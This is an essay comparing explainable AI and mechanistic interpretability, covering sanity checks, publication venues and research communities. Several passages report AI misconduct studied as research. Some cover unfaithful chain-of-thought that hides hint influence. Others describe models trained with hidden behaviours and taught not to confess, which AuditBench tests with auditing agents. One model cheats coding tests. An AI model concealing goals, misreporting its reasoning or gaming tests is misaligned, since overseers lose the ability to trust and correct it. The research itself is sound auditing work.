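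*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 openly available reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion that the user favours a particular answer. In the 10,276 cases where the hint influenced the answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

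These percentages are uncertain, because Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, though a short answer may simply leave things out. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not see an acknowledgement.

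Reasoning can also mislead without leaving out a hint. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked how much each written step mattered. They stopped a model before and after a step, let it finish 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If *V*(*s*) is the probability of that answer from the text so far, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the probability once the model has added step *a*, the step's importance is

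*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and would check again, but this did not change the probability. Later it wrote, in similar words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but well below the best result possible given the measurement noise.

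Du and colleagues also found that letting a small model reason at length raised the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved many of the problems before it began to write. That inference seems too strong, because each of the 50 continuations contained further reasoning, which may have produced the correct answers.

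Their method is close to a saliency method because it restores a single score, the probability of a particular final answer, and attributes it to parts of the text. This weakens the claim that language models made attribution obsolete, at least for questions with a definite answer.

Other researchers compare the written reasoning with the model's internals. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) records a model's activations when it answers directly and when it answers after writing out its reasoning. It then uses sparse autoencoders to check whether both answers rely on the same internal features. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because reasoning that helped should change something inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how the model's internal states and visible wording change over the course of an answer.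 The two changed in more similar ways when the reasoning was faithful, particularly towards the end.

The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes training models to be more faithful. The trainer changes a factor that the model's reasoning described as decisive and rewards the model if its behaviour changes accordingly. This would penalise false reasons, but a model could still earn the reward when a factor it never mentioned also influenced its answers.

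### The order of events

The timing contradicts the explanation that the two fields diverged because one studied image classifiers and the other studied language models. From the start of Olah's circuits work in 2018 until the first paper on transformer circuits at the end of 2021, saliency methods and circuit analysis were alternative ways of studying the same image classifiers.

The safety motive also predated the language models. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described Olah's reasons for the work after long discussions with him, but warned that the account was an interpretation. The most important reason was to catch problems before deployment. Olah's team at OpenAI was already playing an auditing game in which one researcher altered an image network, for instance to make it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher then had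 to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

An audit of image classifiers thus preceded the 2025 audit of a language model, which partly answers the objection that the goal came too late to explain the early circuits work. However, the flaw planted in the earlier audit was only a wrong label, and Hubinger expected such audits to help as long as the AI was not trying to deceive the tools.

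A looser version of the explanation fits the dates better. Sharkey and colleagues connect the rise of mechanistic work to models that generalised in more impressive ways, citing both Inception and GPT-3 as examples. On this view, the important change was from small, simple models to large networks. But they also trace saliency methods to the arrival of large networks, so the same development produced both approaches.

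Researchers have since brought methods used on language models back to image classifiers. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that studies of single neurons had missed, filling gaps in the known family of curve detectors. Sparse autoencoders thus helped with the problem of superposition in both kinds of network.

The move to language widened the gap with user-facing explainable AI in one respect, because circuits researchers were now studying models whose open-ended output gave saliency maps no natural target. But it narrowed the gap with NLP interpretability, at least in methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that circuit analysis was new in computer vision but continued existing work in NLP interpretability. Within three years of the first paper on transformer circuits, Zhao and colleagues presented its methods as part of explainability.

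## The explanation from evaluation: what each field counts as evidence

Researchers can use the same method and still disagree about whether it worked. Suppose explainable AI researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps a person, while interpretability researchers judge it by whether it accurately describes the network. A saliency map that reassures a doctor might misdescribe the network, and an accurate table of a circuit's weights might help nobody in a hospital. Over the years, researchers in each field would then keep methods that those in the other discard. This could explain the split only if researchers applied the standards they professed.

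### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely judged explanations on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". Been Kim also led the work on concept activation vectors. The two researchers proposed three levels of evaluation, from the most expensive to the cheapest:

| Level | Who takes part | Example of a test |
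|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People doing the real task | Whether doctors make better diagnoses with the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people, on a simplified task | Whether someone who sees the explanation and an input can predict the model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Whether the model scores better on a formal proxy, such as using fewer features |

A study of the real task gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system on its intended purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to include a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help other people.

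Proxies need no volunteers, but Doshi-Velez and Kim considered them most appropriate once experiments had shown that people easily understand the type of model in question. If nobody has shown that people understand short decision trees better than long ones, a method that produces shorter trees may not have made the models any easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accepted proxies for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

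This scheme could include safety research. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed safety among the reasons for wanting explanations, and an auditor looking for a dangerous flaw is a person with a real task. But they defined interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human can understand. In their scheme, a proxy that measured whether an explanation is true of the model would count only as a stand-in for usefulness to people. Olah and colleagues objected to this emphasis on usefulness when they proposed truth as a separate standard in 2020.

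### How often explainable AI tests people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128 reported a study with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254. Of the other 125, 109 reported no such study and 16 were off topic.

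The true share is probably higher, because the search required a word such as "user" or "human" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". It would have missed a paper whose abstract used only the common phrase "user study". Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested explanations on users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. They also point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten studies, the share would still be only 7%.

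Many of the 128 studies were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Others recruited students to evaluate tools meant for pilots or doctors. Some researchers asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an explanation that contained obvious errors.

Biecek and Samek (2024), by contrast, complain in *Explain to Question not to Justify* that reviewers too often expect tests on a wide range of users, which makes it hard to publish advanced tools for AI developers. End users never see such tools, and testing a tool for expert radiologists on inexperienced medical students can give misleading results.

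Both observations can be true. Reviewers make these requests about manuscripts that propose new methods, whereas Suh and colleagues counted everything in the database under a broad label, including 4,394 preprints that may never have been reviewed. Authors can also refuse such a request or submit elsewhere. Biecek and Samek give no figures, but if one review in five asked for a user study, many authors would be annoyed and most papers would still appear without one.

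Biecek and Samek's objection is also narrower than it first seems. They would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its intended audience, which can be developers. An experiment in which developers look for a bug with and without the tool would be an application-grounded study in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Visual appeal often guided the design of saliency methods. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed how misleading it could be, with a test that works as follows:

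1. Make a saliency map for one picture, say of a bird, using a trained image classifier.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Fully randomising a trained network's weights erases what it learned about birds, so a map that explains what it learned should change. For example, the gradient of *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

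In tests on Inception v3 and some smaller networks, randomizing the network changed plain gradient maps but left maps from guided backpropagation unchanged, however much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation traces the gradient back through the layers and sets negative values to zero along the way, which gives cleaner pictures.

Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, *x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ. After several layers were randomised, the bird was still recognisable in the map, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The bird remained visible because multiplying by the pixel values copies some of the picture's structure into the map. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the network computes,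 and the map traces the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Finally, they ran an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a neural network or training data, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

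These checks can rule a method out, but a method that passes may still mislead. Whether guided backpropagation fails them is also disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the pictures used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for a random network looked different from those for a trained one. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed on these tasks.

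The sanity checks came from within explainable AI. The researchers, including Been Kim, mostly worked at Google Brain, and they wanted to know whether a saliency map depended on the network at all, regardless of whether anybody liked it. So safety researchers were not the only ones asking whether explanations were true.

### Why Olah chose the word "mechanistic"

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set circuit analysis apart from saliency methods. Several papers had already made researchers sceptical of saliency, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list the 2018 sanity checks among them. In the first circuits article, "mechanistic" described how neurons are implemented in terms of their weights. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition in 2021, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

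The word also implied a standard of evidence, since an experiment on a circuit's weights can refute a claim about the circuit. Olah and colleagues accepted that such claims cover far less than claims about a whole model's behaviour, but hoped researchers could eventually break the large claims down into small ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have since made this standard part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires explanations of a model to be causal and falsifiable.

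The sanity checks are unlikely to have started the circuits work, because Olah began reading weights in 2018 and the checks did not appear until October of that year. They better explain the new name in 2020.

### Ablation, activation patching and case studies

Mechanistic researchers often test a claim by intervening on the network. In an ablation, they switch off a component, for example by setting its activations to zero, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

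Activation patching combines two runs of the model. Suppose the first input is "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which is naturally completed by "Mary". The second input changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the natural completion becomes "John". The researcher repeats the first run but replaces one attention head's activations with those from the second run. If the model then outputs "John", that head carried information about which name appeared twice.

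Both techniques give causal evidence, but only about the inputs the researcher tried. Using them also doesn't distinguish the mechanistic community from NLP interpretability. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, attributed activation patching to a paper from 2022, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

Researchers mostly reported such evidence as case studies of a single circuit, such as the curve detectors or induction heads. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who works on interpretability for AI safety, argued in a series of blog posts that case studies were not enough, and accused the circuits researchers of cherry-picking. Pictures of what a randomly chosen neuron responds to are usually much harder to read than the ones in the best-known articles. Anyone who searches thousands of neurons will also find a few that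 seem to form a neat circuit by chance, and the researchers had not corrected for the number of candidates they considered.

Casper also objected that the tasks were too simple. Researchers had proposed that GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John by discarding any name that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Casper tried a story in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and mentions what Charlie wants, after which Bob gives someone a present. The rule produces "Alice", the only name that appears once. The model correctly answered "Charlie", so the rule did not fully explain how it handles such sentences.

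Casper also objected that human experts had to think of every hypothesis. They could do so because the tasks had simple solutions, but people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with a simple program. Casper saw little practical benefit, because the research had not yet given engineers tools that could compete with existing ways of finding and fixing faults.

Casper wanted benchmarks that measure whether a tool helps someone predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, change that behaviour, or replace the model with a simpler program. He had helped build one in which interpretability tools look for trojans, hidden triggers planted in a network. Like deceptive objectives, trojans are unlikely to show up in ordinary testing. In an interview with Filan (2023), he said that applications give a clearer signal of progress than exploration does, and that people were making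 much the same case for basic science in 2023 as in 2017. He granted that exploratory work was valuable and that some case studies, including the one on curve detectors, were hard to doubt, but he objected that exploration took up most of the effort.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend the case studies, arguing that researchers in a young science don't yet know which hypotheses to consider and that a single number does little to help them find out. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of data that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. They also describe how summary statistics once made a change to their feature-finding method look promising. They realized their mistake only later, when they inspected the features.

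Olah and Jermyn answer the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that some patterns are too detailed to be noise or a fault of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope would have been a discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. They put the weights between curve detectors in the same class. They don't extend this defence to saliency maps, because the visible structure may come from the input image, as the edge detector had also shown.

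That is a good answer when the claim is only that a certain structure exists. It doesn't help with claims about how much of a network consists of such structures, because those also depend on the uninteresting cases. It also doesn't show whether anyone can use the results to find a fault.

### Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders seemed to reduce the need for human labour. They produce many features, and a language model can write a description of each one. An automatic score then measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

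Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the 2018 check on this method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well as those from trained transformers, although a random transformer has learned nothing for the features to describe.

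Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The researchers also made artificial data with known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though these designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

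*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to predict social emotions. The paper argues that AI researchers make similar mistakes, because saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends testing explanations against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain they are.

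These results show that a feature can score highly without being meaningful, but not that every feature is meaningless. In the auditing game of Marks and colleagues, switching certain features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate to a recipe. The editing scores suggest, though, that researchers should repeat such an experiment with random directions before attributing the effect to the autoencoder.

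Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that NLP interpretability had met this problem earlier, in 2018 and 2019, when many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. All three groups therefore relied on scores that random networks could match, and some researchers in each group proposed the same remedy. This agreement suggests that the groups' ideas of evidence were compatible.

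### AuditBench

A test with planted flaws comes closer to what Casper asked for. Abhay Sheshadri, who had led the rebuilding of the auditing game on an open model, then led a much larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered the user, some had a secret loyalty to a country, and some opposed AI regulation when specific laws came up.

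The researchers trained each behaviour into four models, because a tool might work only on models trained in one way. Two of the four learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and the other two from synthetic documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. One method gave the model examples of discreet replies, and a stricter one also penalised revealing replies. According to the announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues, before this training the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. The stricter method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

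The researchers compared 13 configurations of an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In every configuration, the agent could chat with the model under investigation and change that model's standing instructions. One configuration had no added tool, and the other 12 each had one. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits. It could make up to ten guesses at the end of an audit, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged that one of them described the hidden behaviour.

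Black-box tools work only with text. Three of them were also used in the auditing game of Marks and colleagues: prefilling, which means starting the model's reply for it; having the model write the user's side of the conversation; and having it continue a plain text. The researchers made a "scaffolded" version of each, in which a helper model generates many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results together.

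| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user's side | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures come from the paper. The announcement reported a success rate of about 37% with chat alone and, like the paper, rates above 50% for the best black-box tools.

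Steering towards honesty was one of five tools that used the model's internals. It adds a direction to the activations meant to make the model more honest, but it often made models admit to faults they did not have. The best of the five was the activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words.

Internal tools helped most on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stricter training, they averaged between three and four percentage points worse than chat alone. No tool, internal or otherwise, helped much on the hardest models, which had learned from transcripts and received the stricter training, and the best improvement over chat was 2.1 points.

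Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a large difference in one case. With the easiest to audit of the models that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 audits using chat alone, and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and regulation. It succeeded in 15 using scaffolded prefilling. None of the internal tools exposed another model's tendency to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. But when that model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up that clue.

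### A tool's signal and an agent's success

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by having a language model judge whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arose because agents neglected their tools. Those with the plain text-completion tool did not use it in two-thirds of their audits. Other tools distracted them. Agents that read Petri's reports spent less time questioning the model themselves and missed behaviours that agents with only chat usually found. Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code tailored to the test cases, and its sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and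 output formats of competitive programming. The agents saw these features but went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

This gap matters for evaluation in both fields because it shows that an accurate explanation can be useless to its recipient. Explainable AI researchers run user studies for this reason. AuditBench is in effect a user study in which a language model plays the user. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule, researchers should first check that results with the model match results with people. The game run by Marks and colleagues had four human teams, which is too few for that check.

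The numbers also depend on the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not Anthropic's strongest model even when it came out. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. They also warn that flaws planted through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of Petri, reports that results from automated auditors can change with the background information they receive. Other researchers are using the benchmark despite these limits. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses its investigator to look for hidden preferences, such as a fondness for owls, and counts an audit as successful only if the final report names the exact preference.

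### Whether either field met its own standard

Researchers in user-facing explainable AI promised explanations that help people, but most never checked whether theirs did. Suh and colleagues may have badly undercounted the papers that ran such checks, but the survey of leading conferences also found that four in five papers did not test their methods on users.

The mechanistic community set itself the standard of making true claims about networks. It has met that standard for some small circuits, most convincingly for the curve detectors, but not for the overall behaviour of a large language model, where the random baselines cast doubt on the scores that were supposed to show progress. The record is weak on Casper's further standard of usefulness. In AuditBench, the best internal tools did worse than clever prompting, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that attempts to use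 features for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Casper, a critic, and Nanda, a leading practitioner, both contributed to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which states that many practical benefits depend on solving problems that are still open.

If most explainable AI researchers could publish without a user study, the demand for user studies can't have had much influence on which methods they developed. The explanation from evaluation is stronger for 2018 to 2020, when doubts about whether saliency maps were true to the model gave Olah a reason to present circuits as a different kind of research. But those doubts came from explainable AI, and they were about truth, the standard that was supposed to distinguish safety-motivated interpretability.

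The clearest remaining difference is in the final test. Explainable AI researchers test whether a user decides better, while safety researchers test whether an auditor finds the hidden flaw. Each test follows from what the researchers wanted explanations for, so this part of the explanation from evaluation depends on the explanation from goals.

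## The explanation from venues and networks

Two groups of researchers can diverge without disagreeing if they train under different people, publish in different places and seldom meet, because each builds on the work it knows. The best evidence that this happened comes from comparing the mechanistic interpretability community with NLP interpretability. By 2022 both were studying the internals of language models with similar methods, so differences in models or methods cannot explain why they took so little notice of each other.

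### Two communities studying language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe begin their history in 2016, when NLP researchers were looking for grammatical structure inside recurrent networks, which transformers later replaced. Many of them struggled to find an audience until the BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018. It quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and the ACL added its own track for the subject in 2020.

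By then interpretability work was highly visible in NLP. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, starting from every paper published at two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023. Interpretability papers were central to the graph, and researchers outside the subfield often cited them.

Most mechanistic interpretability researchers had not followed NLP. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they came from other parts of machine learning or from outside it. Many joined because they believed that language models could threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Since 2021, many have entered through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Popular tutorials often began their language model readings with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer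 could finish one without reading anything from the previous five years.

The circuits researchers had moved from computer vision to language, and papers in those two fields rarely cite each other. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared citations among papers from NLP conferences, vision conferences and NeurIPS with the rates expected if citations were random. Between 2022 and 2024, each group cited its own papers about twice as often as expected. NLP papers cited vision papers at 6% of the expected rate, and vision papers cited NLP papers at 11%. Much of this must be due to subject matter, since a paper on translation has little reason to cite one on recognising pedestrians. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that early research on the internals of language and vision models was often treated as separate lines of work,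 even though the questions were related.

The forums where mechanistic researchers shared much of their work until mid-2023 included LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Mechanistic researchers may have taken the absence of NLP researchers there as a lack of interest, but many NLP researchers did not know that the discussions existed. Anyone could read the Alignment Forum, but joining it was harder. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that new members must first earn the trust of existing ones, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and that working on AI alignment professionally is not enough. (Transformer is an online publication about AI, and its main funder also supports much AI safety research.)

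Academics also avoided alignment research. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most of them dismissed it as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people react to someone who wants to recruit them to a religion.

Insiders found it hard to say what made their work different. In a 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas suggested in 2024 that the label was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree, but their conclusion is partly circular. They assign papers to a community by the lead authors' networks and background, so the two groups are bound to differ socially. They also found little else that separates the groups, which is more informative.

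### The complaints of 2023

When mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers did not know the literature. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper on reading and controlling language models' internal representations as important, but wrote that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics, including direct precedents and better baselines. Another researcher, Saxon, wrote of people studying large language models who "don't meaningfully engage" with NLP publications. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". These complaints do not settle whether the newcomers' ideas were old ones under new names.

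Belinkov's post named Dan Hendrycks as one of the paper's authors. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and, according to Transformer, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". So at least one of the complaints was about a critic of the circuits approach. He and the circuits researchers had the AI safety community in common, as the explanation from networks would predict.

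These complaints came from people with a stake in the older work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe do not measure how often mechanistic papers overlooked relevant research. But they do show that NLP researchers wanted contact with mechanistic researchers. Belinkov noted that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track and asked mechanistic researchers to submit papers even if they disagreed with other approaches. The organisers of BlackboxNLP 2023 invited some of them to a panel, where Nanda conceded that they were publishing at general machine-learning conferences but still avoiding specialised NLP ones. One deterrent was an ACL policy on preprints, since dropped, and such a rule can keep researchers apart whatever their aims.

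### Casper's account from inside the safety community

Stephen Casper, who criticised circuits research for relying on case studies, also thought that safety researchers had isolated themselves. In 2023 blog posts, he wrote that most interpretability work for AI safety came from a few places, and that its authors were closely connected through personal relationships and the Alignment Forum. He had often heard them advise junior researchers to spend little time on the literature and go straight to projects. He had also heard them divide the field into mechanistic interpretability and "traditional interpretability", a term he found somewhat pejorative.

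Casper used a 2022 survey of research on networks' internals, which he wrote with Räuker and colleagues, to show how much safety-motivated interpretability researchers were leaving out. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew significantly on work by the safety community. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the surveyors chose how to divide the subsections, and a subsection on a neglected method counts as much as one on a popular method. A small group may also have good reasons to specialise. The advice to read little would be more damaging, but Casper was reporting what he had heard in conversation.

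Casper also observed that safety researchers mostly analysed neural networks after training rather than training them to be easier to understand, though he argued that the two approaches almost always work well together. He guessed that this was because the field was small and had inherited its founders' habits. If so, social ties between researchers explain this choice of method, which the goal of safety does not explain.

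The safety goal might still explain it. Casper himself noted elsewhere that making models more interpretable usually makes them less capable. Companies competing to build the most capable models would be reluctant to accept that loss, so anyone checking those models for hidden objectives would have to study them as they were.

### The argument against publishing

Some safety researchers worried that successful interpretability research could do harm, because a company that understood its models better could make them more powerful. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) examined this argument. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan recalled that they wrote it partly because of concern about H3, a new language-model architecture that some people saw as a product of interpretability research.

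Hobbhahn and Chan found very few cases in which interpreting a network had led to a more capable one. They did not find this reassuring, since the research might not yet have been good enough to help with either capabilities or safety. They recommended that researchers publish work widely if it had low potential to advance capabilities, and first show it to a few trusted people and organisations if that potential was high.

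Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, said that if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared results freely with one another but withheld them from the rest of the world. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy and thought that newcomers worried far too much about the issue. He thought that choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it, because work that would be harmful to publish was probably not worth doing.

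Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Hobbhahn and Chan for the claim that some people in the alignment community argued against publishing. This description fits Soares better than Hobbhahn and Chan, who thought publishing was clearly good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment. They considered mechanistic interpretability especially suitable for academic venues because it was less speculative than other safety work and overlapped with established fields.

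Fear of helping AI companies probably did little to separate the communities. Hobbhahn and Chan's post appeared in 2023, near the end of the period when most of the work stayed on forums, so it can't show how many people had held back for this reason in earlier years. The forums were also public, so someone determined to keep a result from AI companies would not have posted it on LessWrong. Hobbhahn and Chan did, however, consider a forum post a milder form of publication than a paper, because it usually had few readers, most of them interested in alignment.

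### Why researchers preferred forums

In *Publish or perish* (2023), Krueger describes urging safety researchers outside academia to write papers for machine-learning conferences. They replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that staying out of the literature protects researchers from competition, because outsiders who want to work on the subject have to come to them. Several readers objected that anyone could follow a link to a forum post. Krueger answered that the point was about incentives and was not an accusation of bad motives.

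The discussion under Krueger's post was about AI safety research in general, but its arguments apply to interpretability. A reader who had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong argued that peer review badly slowed the exchange of ideas, and that experts discussed journal articles in private while forum readers discussed posts in the open. Another reader estimated that preparing work for conferences would at least halve the amount of research some people did. Speed mattered especially to those who expected powerful AI soon. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI was like three years elsewhere.

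Other readers thought the drawbacks were larger than forum writers realised. One had shown LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning, who had never heard of the authors and could not judge the claims without more mathematics or code. Another, who wrote for both forums and journals, thought reviewers would quickly demolish some forum work for repeating research its authors did not know about. Forum commenters can catch many mistakes, but they are unlikely to notice repeated research if they have read the same things as the author.

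### Where explainable AI appears, and what the counts measure

Explainable AI has never had a single main venue either. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, found communities working on it in many disciplines, including medicine, psychology and law, that seldom shared venues. Work on explanations for users often appears at CHI and CSCW, conferences on how people use computers, and at FAccT and AIES, which deal with fairness, accountability and ethics. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME at a data-mining conference, and a Harvard law journal published an influential article on explaining a decision by describing what would have changed it. Since 2023 the field has also had its own conference, the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence.

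People who read only machine-learning conference papers therefore get a partial view of explainable AI. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) found that 11% of explainability papers at three such conferences included a user study. The paper notes that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which it did not survey.

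Published counts of the two fields differ greatly because they cover different venues. Two of the other counts come from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which tracks fast-growing subjects, and *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on the mechanisms inside models.

| Count | Where the papers came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science, 2024 | 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence", 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" |
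| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar, up to December 2022 | 5,199 on explainable AI, across disciplines |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2024 | 617 on explainability: 19% mechanistic, 18% feature attribution |
| *Topical Phase Transitions* | Three venues, 2025 | 100 on mechanistic interpretability |
| *Mechanist* | Papers and research blogs | About 13,000 on mechanisms inside models |

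In Web of Science, papers on explainable AI outnumber those on mechanistic interpretability by 85 to 1. At the three machine-learning conferences, mechanistic papers are about as common as papers on saliency methods. The conference figures make a fairer comparison because the papers went through similar selection. They suggest that the gap in Web of Science comes largely from explainable AI's spread through other disciplines and from the exact phrases people search for. The conference figures are still rough because a language model classified the papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%.

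The mix also varies by conference. At the ACL's 2025 conference, 27% of explainability papers were mechanistic and 9% were about feature attribution. At CVPR, a computer-vision conference, the figures were 8% and 23%. This difference fits the explanation from venues, but it fits the explanation from models equally well, because ACL covers language and CVPR covers images.

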